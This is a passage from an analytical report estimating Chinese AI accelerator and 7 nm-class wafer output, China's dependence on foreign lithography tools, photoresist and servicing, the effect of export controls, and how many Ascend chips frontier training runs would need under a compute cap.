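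McGuire describes his high case of 800,000 as double the highest public estimates for 2025, but SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number three months earlier, and IDC later counted slightly more. His high case is therefore the better guide to that year. His conclusion about Nvidia still holds, because even in the high case Huawei makes only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027.

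### Shipped or produced

Production and shipment counts can differ because an accelerator made in December may reach its buyer in January or sit in a warehouse. Patel and colleagues use "production" and "shipped" for the same figures, while IDC counts only cards shipped in China. For Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, Tom's Hardware cites an expected output of 142,000 accelerators in 2025, while IDC counted 116,000 shipped. The gap may partly reflect the different measures, but the forecast may also have been too high.

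In autumn 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make 600,000 Ascends in 2026, double the number for 2025. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire took the implied 300,000 for 2025 as support for the Commerce Department's estimate. But according to a news report quoted by IEEE ComSoc, the projections included dies that Huawei already had in inventory, so they didn't measure how many SMIC could make. The 300,000 figure also looks far too low as a total for 2025 compared with IDC's count.

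The best-supported figure for 2025 is about 800,000 accelerators. Three estimates match it, but they are not all independent, because Epoch AI takes many of its inputs from SemiAnalysis. IDC's count is better confirmation, but the press reports of it do not explain its method.

Some of those who publish or repeat such figures also benefit from making them higher or lower. McGuire argues that American chip companies gain from exaggerating Chinese output, because Washington had begun to allow sales of chips slightly better than China's best. Officials who defend the export controls have an incentive to understate it.

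### Where the 1.5 million come from

Epoch AI builds its estimate for 2026 from the memory available for each product:

| Accelerator | Memory | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower than HBM, probably domestic | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Domestic HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
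| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

A third of these accelerators contain foreign HBM, but that third supplies 43% of the computing power because the older 910C, which uses the foreign memory, has more computing power per chip than either version of the 950. With domestic memory alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s.

Patel and colleagues' much lower forecast for 2026 covers only accelerators with domestic HBM, so it is comparable with the 240,000 in the table.

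Chinese HBM is running late, and without the 240,000 accelerators that depend on it, the total falls to 760,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate for the largest category relies on a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that figure was also a plan rather than a count of chips shipped.

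### Nvidia's output

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is 26 times Huawei's computing power, because Nvidia will make 3.9 times as many accelerators and each will be on average 6.6 times as powerful. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the most favourable end of Epoch AI's range.

Nvidia's total depends on how many of its accelerators are Rubins, which began shipping only late in the year. If all 5.9 million were B300s, they would equal about 13 million H100s, and Huawei's output would still be only 7% of Nvidia's.

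At 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, Huawei makes about 100 an hour, so it would take about 16 hours to make the 1,600 that would break a strict compute cap.

McGuire assumes Huawei will make only Ascend 950s in 2027, so his high case of 4 million accelerators has the computing power of about 2 million H100s. If the faster 960DT arrives early that year as planned, Huawei could reach the same computing power with fewer accelerators, but each would need more HBM.

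### 45,000 wafers a month, or fewer than 20,000?

Estimates of China's 7 nm-class capacity differ almost as much as estimates of its accelerator production. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's capacity alone at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative. In February 2026, Nikkei Asia reported that the whole country made fewer than 20,000 a month and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. One of its sources described a target of 500,000 more by 2030.

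Nikkei Asia does not say whether its figures are monthly or yearly, but they must be monthly. McGuire told ChinaTalk that China makes more than 50 million smartphone chips a year. At 321 working phone dies per wafer, as in the earlier yield example, those chips alone take about 13,000 wafers a month.

The two estimates may measure different stages of an expansion. SemiAnalysis estimated how many wafers SMIC's plants would be able to process at the end of the year, while Nikkei Asia's sources described current output. A new line can take many months to reach its planned capacity. SMIC's high utilisation in 2026 does not show whether this explains the difference, because the published rate covers the whole company.

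The demand for wafers offers another check:

| SMIC's output in 2025 | Ascend wafers per month | Phone wafers per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 Ascend dies, 18% yield | 3,000 | 13,000 | 16,000 |
| 2.5 million Ascend dies, 18% yield | 15,000 | 13,000 | 28,000 |
| 2.5 million Ascend dies, 40% yield | 6,500 | 11,000 | 17,500 |

The Commerce Department's estimate, in the first row, needs well under Nikkei Asia's 20,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues' die forecast needs more than 20,000 at the same yield, but it fits within that number if 40% of Ascend dies worked, as the Financial Times's sources claimed and CSIS's sources denied. The last row leaves few wafers for other chip designers. Much of the disagreement about Huawei's output may therefore come from the disputed yield.

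SemiAnalysis says that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies per month, but it probably means per year. A wafer has room for only about 80 of the 910C's dies, so 20,000 wafers would provide about 1.6 million a month even if every die worked. At 14 working dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would provide about 3.4 million dies a year.

### What 100,000 wafers would provide

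If China reached its target and used half the wafers for the Ascend 950PR, it would have enough logic for about 12 million accelerators a year after packaging losses, or about 6 million H100-equivalents. That is seven times Huawei's output in 2026. HBM would not limit this plan. By the earlier estimate, the 950PR's slower memory would take about 16 weeks of CXMT's total output, which China could supply by making much less ordinary memory.

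The calculation assumes that 35% of the 950's dies work. TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China's Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) put yields on SMIC's N+3 and N+4 processes at around 20%, but did not give a die size. If the 950's yield is also 20%, the estimate falls from 12 million accelerators to about 7 million. TrendForce also doubted that SMIC could expand much, because SMIC has trouble importing equipment and spare parts.

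### Hua Hong and Huawei's own plants

The expansion no longer depends on SMIC alone. Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips and plans to process several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. The article calls this small-scale production compared with TSMC's 1.3 million wafers a month across all its processes.

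With SMIC's yield in the earlier example, 3,000 wafers a month would still provide the logic for 900,000 Ascend 950s a year before packaging losses. A new line's yield would probably be much lower at first. The only customer heise names is Biren, a smaller Chinese designer.

Huawei is also building chip plants. Patel and colleagues estimate that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They cite reports that its plants could together produce more than SMIC in 2026.

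A February 2026 report in Nikkei Asia suggests a slower start. It describes PengXinWei, a Huawei-linked company, as a base for research and pilot production. Another Huawei-linked company, Dongguan Guangmao, was still aiming to make chips more advanced than 10 nm. Neither Huawei nor these companies have published output figures, so an outsider could easily miss a plant that had begun volume production.

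Even with the new plants, the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until the middle or second half of 2028, according to SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*). Computing chips might remain scarce after that.

### The other Chinese designers

Most estimates of Chinese output cover only Huawei. IDC counted 1.65 million accelerator cards from all Chinese companies in 2025, of which Huawei shipped about half. Alibaba's T-Head shipped 265,000, while Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin each shipped 116,000. Smaller companies shipped the remaining cards, about 340,000.

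These numbers do not show that China's domestic computing power is twice Huawei's, because the cards vary greatly in speed and foreign foundries may have made some of the dies. An executive at a Chinese chip designer told Nikkei Asia that such companies used to go to TSMC or Samsung by default.

China's AI chip designers now compete for the same domestic wafers. TrendForce names seven, including Huawei, that rely on SMIC's N+2 process for their best products. According to Nikkei Asia, Cambricon, T-Head and the server maker Sugon are next in line after Huawei, followed by smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX.

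Cambricon wanted to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its expected output for 2025. TrendForce thought SMIC's limited capacity would make this difficult, and that volume production of Cambricon's next chip might be delayed until the second half of the year. Adding up the companies' targets would exaggerate national output, because two companies may be counting on the same wafers.

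### Are the controls working or backfiring?

McGuire and Epoch AI both see Huawei's low output as evidence that American export controls work. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 is about a fifth of the computing power that Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could produce with unlimited HBM.

McGuire adds that Chinese output is growing linearly while demand for AI computing grows exponentially. Measured in H100-equivalents, his high case is close to linear, growing from about 0.6 million in 2025 to 1.3 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. The number of accelerators in that case at least doubles each year, but total computing power grows more slowly because he assumes that Huawei switches from the 910C to the weaker 950. A large supply of 960DTs in 2027 would make growth faster than linear.

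The opposing view is that the controls have created a guaranteed market for Chinese chips. Designers that would have used TSMC now send their orders and money to domestic plants, which can use both to expand and improve. In 2025, Chinese companies supplied 41% of the accelerator cards shipped in China and Nvidia 55%, according to IDC figures in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported that by autumn 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu had said Ascends were outselling Nvidia's products in China. Tom's Hardware cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that domestic companies will meet about 86% of Chinese demand by 2030.

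Market share is weak evidence for this view, because Huawei's share rises whenever Nvidia sells less, even if Huawei makes no more chips. Growth in output is more persuasive. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's estimates suggest that output will have roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, although much of it depended on foreign parts.

Some people who stress China's progress also give reasons to doubt that U.S. controls caused it. Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology institute, told Ma that domestic substitution would continue whether the United States tightened or eased its controls. Patel and colleagues, arguing from the other side, also note that China's push for self-sufficiency began before the controls. If they are right, selling China more foreign chips would not stop it from building plants.

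The controls have clearly limited China's computing power in 2025 and 2026. They may also leave it with a larger domestic industry in the 2030s than it would otherwise have had, but it is too early to tell from current output.

Imports and domestic plants would create different problems for a compute cap. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026. H200s have the same peak speed as H100s, so these would provide 3.4 times the computing power of Huawei's entire output that year. But Nvidia would have sales records to give inspectors, and an embargo could stop further deliveries. A domestic plant would add computing power more slowly but could keep running after an embargo as long as it had parts and materials.

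## How dependent are domestic fabs on foreign tools, parts and materials?

If every foreign supplier cut China off on the day of a breakout, its 7 nm-class plants could probably keep running for months at close to their current output. Chinese companies own far more lithography machines than that output requires and could take parts from the spare ones, but expanding production would be much harder.

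The shortages would arrive at different times. A plant uses photoresist, the light-sensitive film on each wafer, every day. Machine parts wear out over months or years, and new machines are needed mainly to expand a plant. The times below are rough because Chinese companies don't publish their inventories.

| Foreign supply | When its loss would probably hurt | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist and other chemicals | When stocks run out or spoil, within about a year | Printing stops |
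| Spare parts | Weeks to years, depending on the part | Individual machines stop |
| Specialist servicing | From about six months | Slower machines, more defects |
| New scanners and metrology (measurement and inspection) tools | After plants have installed their stockpiles | Growth stops |

### China's stock of immersion scanners

SMIC prints its finest patterns with *immersion scanners*, DUV machines that hold water between the lens and the wafer. ASML makes nearly all of them. The best available count for China comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which wants a complete ban on selling them there. The centre counted 343 deliveries since 2012, including 270 of ASML's NXT:1980i, 22 of the NXT:2050i and six of the NXT:2000i, according to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026).

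All three models can pattern 7 nm-class chips. TSMC used the NXT:1980i for its first 7 nm process, and the other two are more advanced. An NXT:1980i can align its patterns with another machine's to within 2.5 nm, half the margin in the earlier example of cutting SMIC's finest wires.

CTS counted deliveries, so some of these scanners may be out of use or still in storage. *Lithography War* (lithos_graphein, 2026), by a pseudonymous engineer who claims 30 years in the field, puts the number in operation at about 350 and their value at more than $25 billion. TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023) gives a much larger figure because it covers ASML's whole installed base, including measuring equipment and older lithography machines.

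More than half of the 343 scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025. CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for a total of over €11.6 billion, or roughly €65 million each. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) also estimates about 90 immersion scanners for 2024, based on ASML's worldwide shipments and China's share of sales. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners worldwide in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, so China would have received about two thirds of them.

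The Netherlands has required an export licence for the NXT:1980i since September 2024. If the CTS estimates are right, the requirement barely reduced sales in its first full year, presumably because the Dutch government approved most licence applications.

Purchases have since slowed. Caixin Global (2026) reported that ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, down from 33% in 2025. But Gerke's *China hortet ASML-Technik* reports that the scanners Chinese plants have stockpiled should be enough for several years of expansion.

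### How many scanners does a plant need?

The number of scanners a plant needs is

scanners = wafers per month × exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per scanner per month

In 2023, Patel and colleagues estimated that 15 scanners could support about 30,000 wafers a month on a 7 nm-class process. They assumed 60 exposures per wafer and 165 exposures an hour per scanner, so the estimate holds only if the scanners never stop. If they print 80% of the time, each makes about 95,000 exposures a month, and the plant needs 19 scanners.

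The next table uses the 80% figure. Its last column allows for a more demanding process with 80 immersion exposures per wafer.

| 7 nm-class wafers per month | Scanners at 60 exposures | Scanners at 80 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (upper end of Nikkei Asia's figure for current output) | 13 | 17 |
| 45,000 (SemiAnalysis's estimate of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025) | 29 | 38 |
| 100,000 (China's reported target) | 64 | 85 |
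| 500,000 (reported further expansion by 2030) | 316 | 421 |

China already has enough scanners for 100,000 wafers a month, but most of them are used to make other chips. SMIC and Hua Hong use immersion scanners for 28 nm chips, and memory makers need them too. If each of CXMT's 350,000 monthly wafers took 20 immersion exposures, the company would need 74 scanners. Moving scanners from memory to logic could worsen the shortage of HBM.

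The American Enterprise Institute calculates that the scanners bought in 2024 alone could sustain several million 7 nm-class wafers if they ran at top speed all year. With the table's assumptions, 90 scanners would still support between 107,000 and 143,000 wafers a month, at least five times the current output reported by Nikkei Asia. A shortage of scanners is therefore unlikely to explain the low output. Other tools, or the time it takes to start up new production lines, are more likely reasons.

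### What would run out first?

Photoresist is probably the most urgent problem. Four Japanese companies supply 72.5% of the photoresist for 193 nm lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, and Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the immersion type. Photoresist also typically spoils within six to twelve months, so a state can't stockpile a decade's supply. It would have to maintain a reserve by continually using the oldest bottles and replacing them.

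Fabs need only small amounts of photoresist. If each exposure uses 2 millilitres, a fab processing 20,000 wafers a month with 60 exposures each needs about 29 tonnes a year. One Chinese company, Nata Opto-electronic, has a plant that can make 50 tonnes a year, but it has sold little even though its photoresist passed a customer's tests in 2020. The difficulty is quality, because a resist that responds slightly differently to light changes the width of the printed lines, so the fab has to adjust its process and may lose yield. Another Chinese supplier, Xuzhou B&C, says its products can be used for processes as advanced as 14 nm, but its chairman expects mass production of China's core advanced resists to take another five years.

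Three companies supply more than 80% of the lasers for 193 nm scanners. Two have factories or headquarters in the United States, and the third is Japanese. The Chinese supplier, RSLaser, has a prototype meant for 90 nm and 65 nm-class machines. In 2022, Japan's Tokyo Electron had 89% of the market for machines that coat wafers with resist and develop the pattern afterwards. A Chinese competitor, Kingsemi, has reached the 28 nm class.

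Chinese fabs have already turned to independent engineers and grey-market parts to get around restrictions on foreign servicing. ASML is still allowed to do basic maintenance, but not to make upgrades that improve performance beyond narrow limits, according to Tom's Hardware. Its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said that it can service most of its machines in China, but not with American spare parts that fall under export controls.

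In an emergency, fabs could also dismantle idle scanners for parts. Suppose a laser part wears out after a year of use, and the copies in idle scanners are half worn on average. At 80 exposures per wafer, producing 20,000 wafers a month takes 17 of the 270 NXT:1980i scanners, and parts from the other 253 would keep those 17 running for more than seven years. Producing 100,000 wafers a month takes 85 scanners, and parts from the remaining 185 would last only 13 months.

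This is the optimistic case, because it assumes that the state would sacrifice nearly all other production on these scanners, including memory, and that local engineers could recalibrate the machines. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the scanners need specialist maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. lithos_graphein adds that the scanners generate diagnostic data that even the plants running them can't see.

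Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) were much more pessimistic about China's chances. In *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, they expected a rule covering equipment with any American content, from any country, to leave existing plants "severely handicapped if not inoperable within six months". Such a rule would also affect etching, deposition and metrology tools, which the scanner example does not cover.

No one has tested that forecast. American citizens and companies already can't service equipment in restricted Chinese plants, yet SMIC has kept expanding. But Dutch and Japanese suppliers continued to help, and restricted plants were near unrestricted ones. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings connected by an automated bridge that carries wafers between them. One was on the American blacklist, while the other could import advanced tools, supposedly to make older chips.

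Even six months would be long enough to break a strict compute cap. That would take 3,200 Ascend 950s, which need about 170 logic wafers at the yields in the earlier example. China could have made as many as 120,000 wafers at 7 nm-class nodes by then.

### Which tools can China make itself?

Domestic companies supplied 35% of the equipment that Chinese plants bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Their share was above 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography, mostly for older chips and packaging.

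China's chip toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition. Naura, which makes both kinds of tool, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by sales in 2025, and AMEC, an etching specialist, increased its revenue by more than 30%. But these figures include equipment for every kind of chip, so they don't show how much of a 7 nm-class line China could equip by itself. China is weaker in metrology, and CSIS blamed a shortage of metrology tools for SMIC's slow progress on yield. SiCarrier, a company widely linked to Huawei, showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including some for metrology.

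In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was making immersion scanners. "Mass production" meant about five machines in 2026 and a target of 20 in 2027, while ASML ships about 130 a year. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna, which took over engineers from the state scanner maker SMEE and the Huawei-affiliated start-up Yuliangsheng. SMEE had announced an immersion scanner capable of 28 nm production in 2023, but no plant put it into use.

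SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng scanner since September 2025. The Financial Times compared it with an ASML model from 2008. Aishengna's first machines are also going to SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT for testing. Many of the machines' critical components come from Japan, so an embargo could stop production of the scanners as well.

Printing a 7 nm-class pattern once does not show that a scanner is ready for production, which requires aligning dozens of layers on thousands of wafers at a useful speed and without constant repairs. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* stresses that advanced chipmaking needs high throughput as well as precision. Aishengna has not published its scanner's speed or alignment accuracy.

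Forecasts of when China will have a useful domestic scanner differ widely. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese immersion scanners to reach high-volume manufacturing in two to five years. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* starts from how long ASML took and gives a median forecast of 2035 for a commercially viable scanner that can make 7 nm chips.

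A country copying an existing machine may develop it faster than ASML did, and a state attempting a breakout doesn't need a commercially viable scanner. Suppose a domestic scanner runs at half the speed in the earlier example and works only half the time. At 80 exposures per wafer, the 25 scanners planned for 2026 and 2027 could print about 9,000 wafers a month, and one scanner could print the 170 wafers for a strict cap in about two weeks. The scanners would still need to align the layers accurately enough for the chips to work, and no published evidence shows that they can.

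### The EUV prototype

China's EUV programme is further from production. The prototype in Shenzhen can generate EUV light but had not exposed a wafer by August 2026. Huawei coordinates the more than 3,000 researchers who work on the programme. The government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters's sources considered 2030 more realistic. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats 2030 as the earliest date for commercial use. UBS expects no viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines within a decade.

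The light source is one reason for the delay. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with about 600 watts in ASML's production machines. With the same optics and photoresist, a 100-watt scanner would need about six times as long for each exposure. A state could accept that for a small number of chips, but the machine also needs extremely precise mirrors and must run reliably. A breakout in the next few years would almost certainly depend on DUV.

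### Why allied controls arrive late

The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019. It began requiring licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion scanners in 2023, and added the NXT:1980i in 2024. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, by the House Select Committee on the CCP, points out that American restrictions on less advanced immersion scanners apply only to particular companies, so other Chinese buyers could still get them.

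The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because those countries have their own export controls. In 2025, Patel and colleagues found that the Netherlands and Japan often adopted matching rules six months later or not at all. Japanese companies used the gap to sell years' worth of equipment at higher prices, while their American competitors were barred from those sales. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected to be blacklisted, but it wasn't.

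The allies have largely matched American restrictions on particular types of machine, but not those on particular companies or uses. Parts are another gap. Judith Huismans, a China expert at RAND Europe, said in an article by Martindale that the Dutch government had no export controls on the parts in question, and suggested that governments consider adding them.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to close these gaps. It would ban sales of immersion scanners to China and, according to Tom's Hardware, servicing of the installed ones. lithos_graphein mentions the servicing ban only in the Senate version. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States acted alone, which it could do because many foreign machines contain American parts. For example, ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes its lasers in California.

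The bill's future was uncertain in December 2026. Lawmakers had tied it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass by the end of the year. But IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported on 8 December that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the proposal was too broad and might slip to 2027. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to oppose it, and the European Commission had said that allies should agree on export restrictions together. The bill could also affect Japan's Nikon, Canon and Tokyo Electron.

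### Would tighter controls still work?

Supporters of tighter controls argue that China still depends on foreign scanners for every advanced chip it makes. The American Enterprise Institute recommends restricting scanners based on their capabilities, regardless of the buyer, and ending maintenance of those that can make near-frontier chips. CTS also wants to restrict spare parts and servicing for advanced plants.

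lithos_graphein thinks a servicing ban would backfire badly. While ASML looks after the scanners, Chinese plants have little reason to risk using a domestic one, and even Nikon has struggled to get its immersion scanners into advanced plants. If ASML had to leave, Aishengna could take over the maintenance, dismantle the scanners and collect the diagnostic data it needs to improve its own. lithos_graphein would rather wait for the chips that China makes with today's scanners to become obsolete.

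Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues instead that continued servicing by American and allied companies speeds up China's development of its own tools. Patel and colleagues described one way this can happen. Chinese plants often run the same experiments on a domestic machine and a foreign one placed side by side, which works best when the foreign machine is well maintained. Both mechanisms are plausible, and the public evidence doesn't show which is stronger. China can already take apart any scanner it owns, so its main gains from a servicing ban would be the diagnostic data, if its engineers could extract it, and a stronger reason to use domestic machines.

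Export controls are only part of the reason China is replacing foreign tools with domestic ones. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* shows that the Made in China 2025 technical roadmap already called for domestic immersion scanners before 2025, a target China missed, and EUV machines before 2030. The controls probably helped domestic makers of tools that are easier to produce, whose market share more than tripled in three years. But since the end of 2025, companies adding capacity have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, so loosening the controls would not remove the pressure to buy domestic tools.

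China already has enough scanners to make 100,000 7 nm-class wafers a month, so a ban on new ones would come too late to prevent that output, but it could make the larger expansion planned for 2030 much harder. A servicing ban could reduce existing output, especially if it also covered parts and other kinds of equipment.

For a compute cap, the timing of a servicing ban matters as much as its strength. A ban imposed now would give Chinese plants years to find other parts and train their own engineers before any breakout. If governments instead allow servicing to continue, they can threaten to stop it on the day a breakout begins, when the plants are least prepared. That threat would be most useful against a long surge, and would do little against a state that needed only a few hundred wafers or had already made them. Waiting for the chips to become obsolete, as lithos_graphein suggests, would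 not help, since old accelerators can break a fixed cap too.

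## How many domestic accelerators would a frontier training run need?

The number of chips for a training run depends on the size of the run and the time available:

chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

An Ascend 950 can perform about 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second. At 35% utilisation, meaning that 35% of this peak speed goes into the model's own arithmetic, it completes 3 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days would need about 276,000 of these chips. Reaching the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold that Scher and colleagues propose would take about 33,000 chip-days, or 1,000 chips for 33 days.

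| Arithmetic | Utilisation | Chips for 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days | Chips for 10²⁴ FLOP in 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 50% | 193,000 | 700 |
| 8-bit | 35% | 276,000 | 1,000 |
| 8-bit | 20% | 482,000 | 1,750 |
| 16-bit | 35% | 501,000 | 1,820 |
| 16-bit | 20% | 877,000 | 3,190 |

The 35% figure is probably optimistic for the 950. In 2025 Huawei reported more than 50% for Pangu Ultra, a model that uses all its parameters for every token, but tuned runs of large mixture-of-experts models have reached only 30% to 34%. All of these runs used older Ascend chips, which have no 8-bit floating-point hardware. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the speed of the 950's arithmetic units but not of its memory or network, so the units would be idle more often. Published figures also usually leave out the hours when a cluster is down for repairs.

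*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) allows for such losses and estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days to complete a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The central estimate implies that each chip delivers only about 11% of its 8-bit peak. At that rate, the 10²⁷ run would need about 850,000 chips.

### How large are frontier runs now?

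Outsiders usually estimate a training run's compute as six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token of training text. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters to process each token, and the estimate counts only those. LongCat-2.0, a model by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ FLOP. If every parameter had been active, it would have taken 33 times as much.

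The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend has held, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use around 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, though developers rarely publish the figure. A run that large would need 1.4 million Ascend 950s for 120 days at 35% utilisation, almost as many accelerators as Huawei makes in a year.

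A model can come close to the best with far less compute. Kimi K3, by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, and Western commentators have called it frontier-class. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham put its pre-training at 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a twentieth of Grok 4's. Moonshot has not said how much text it used, so they assumed the same amount as LongCat, 35 trillion tokens. If their estimate is roughly right, a run like K3's needs 6,600 Ascend 950s for 120 days at 35% utilisation. At the slower rate they assume, it needs about 20,000, which is about five days of Huawei's accelerator production.

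### Enough for the run, but not for the work around it

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s. A 10²⁷ FLOP training run would occupy about a quarter of them at 35% utilisation, and about four fifths at the slower rate. Huawei could supply one very large run, even with less than 4% of Nvidia's output. But only 320,000 of the 950s are 950DTs, the training version, and most of those depend on Chinese HBM that is behind schedule.

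Developers also need computing to test designs and data on smaller models before the final run, and to improve the resulting model with reinforcement learning afterward. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may take a fifth or less of a programme's total computing. On that basis, a 10²⁷ FLOP run belongs to a programme of at least 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would keep the same 276,000 chips busy for 600 days. They estimate that a mostly domestic programme on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year.

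After training, the developer also needs accelerators to run the model for its users. According to a leaked transcript of an investors' meeting, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that these could process 3 to 5 trillion tokens a day running DeepSeek's larger V4 model, or 11 to 17 trillion running mostly the smaller one. They estimate the company's paid demand at 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, so serving customers alone could take up all of these accelerators.

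When MiniMax launched its M4 model in December 2026, the company's founder gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

A government could take chips from customers, but a large training run needs them in one place, on one network. Chips from other Chinese designers use different software and number formats, so they are more useful for experiments and running trained models than for expanding an Ascend cluster.

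Some domestic accelerators are already concentrated at a single site. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes an operating data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs. At 30% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that site would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 hours. A K3-scale run would take 12 days, and a 10²⁷ run 16 months. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes reported plans for a larger site in the same region, with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs. That cluster could finish a 10²⁷ run in about seven months at 35% utilisation, or 21 months at the slower rate. It would also use half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026.

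A smaller cluster can complete the same training run by taking longer. Over a full year, the 10²⁷ run would need about 91,000 chips instead of 276,000. Epoch AI finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But a very long run commits the developer to the methods available at the start, and a rival that starts later with better methods can finish first.

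### Frontier models from older chips

OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on Nvidia's 12 nm V100. The run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which 1,000 Ascend 950s could do in ten days at 35% utilisation. OpenAI has not named the chips it used for GPT-4, released in 2023, but according to most accounts they were A100s, made on TSMC's 7 nm process. That run took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by outside estimates, which 5,500 Ascend 950s could do in 120 days at the same utilisation.

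Chips made on processes no better than SMIC's have therefore trained the best model of their day. In December 2025, Lee estimated that the largest data centre could complete more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs in a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Horinger could complete about three in the same time.

OpenAI had Nvidia's mature software, though, and well-tested clusters. Developers using Ascend have had to build much of that for themselves.

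### What developers have trained on Ascend

| Model | Developer | Chips | Work done | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | Huawei | About 6,000 Ascends | Pre-training | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | Shenzhen institutes and Huawei | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Post-training | 34% |
| Xing 4, 285B version (2026) | China Telecom | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | Pre-training | Unpublished |
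| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Meituan | More than 50,000, unnamed | Full training | Unpublished |

*Pre-training* is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Post-training* then teaches it to follow instructions, solve problems or use tools.

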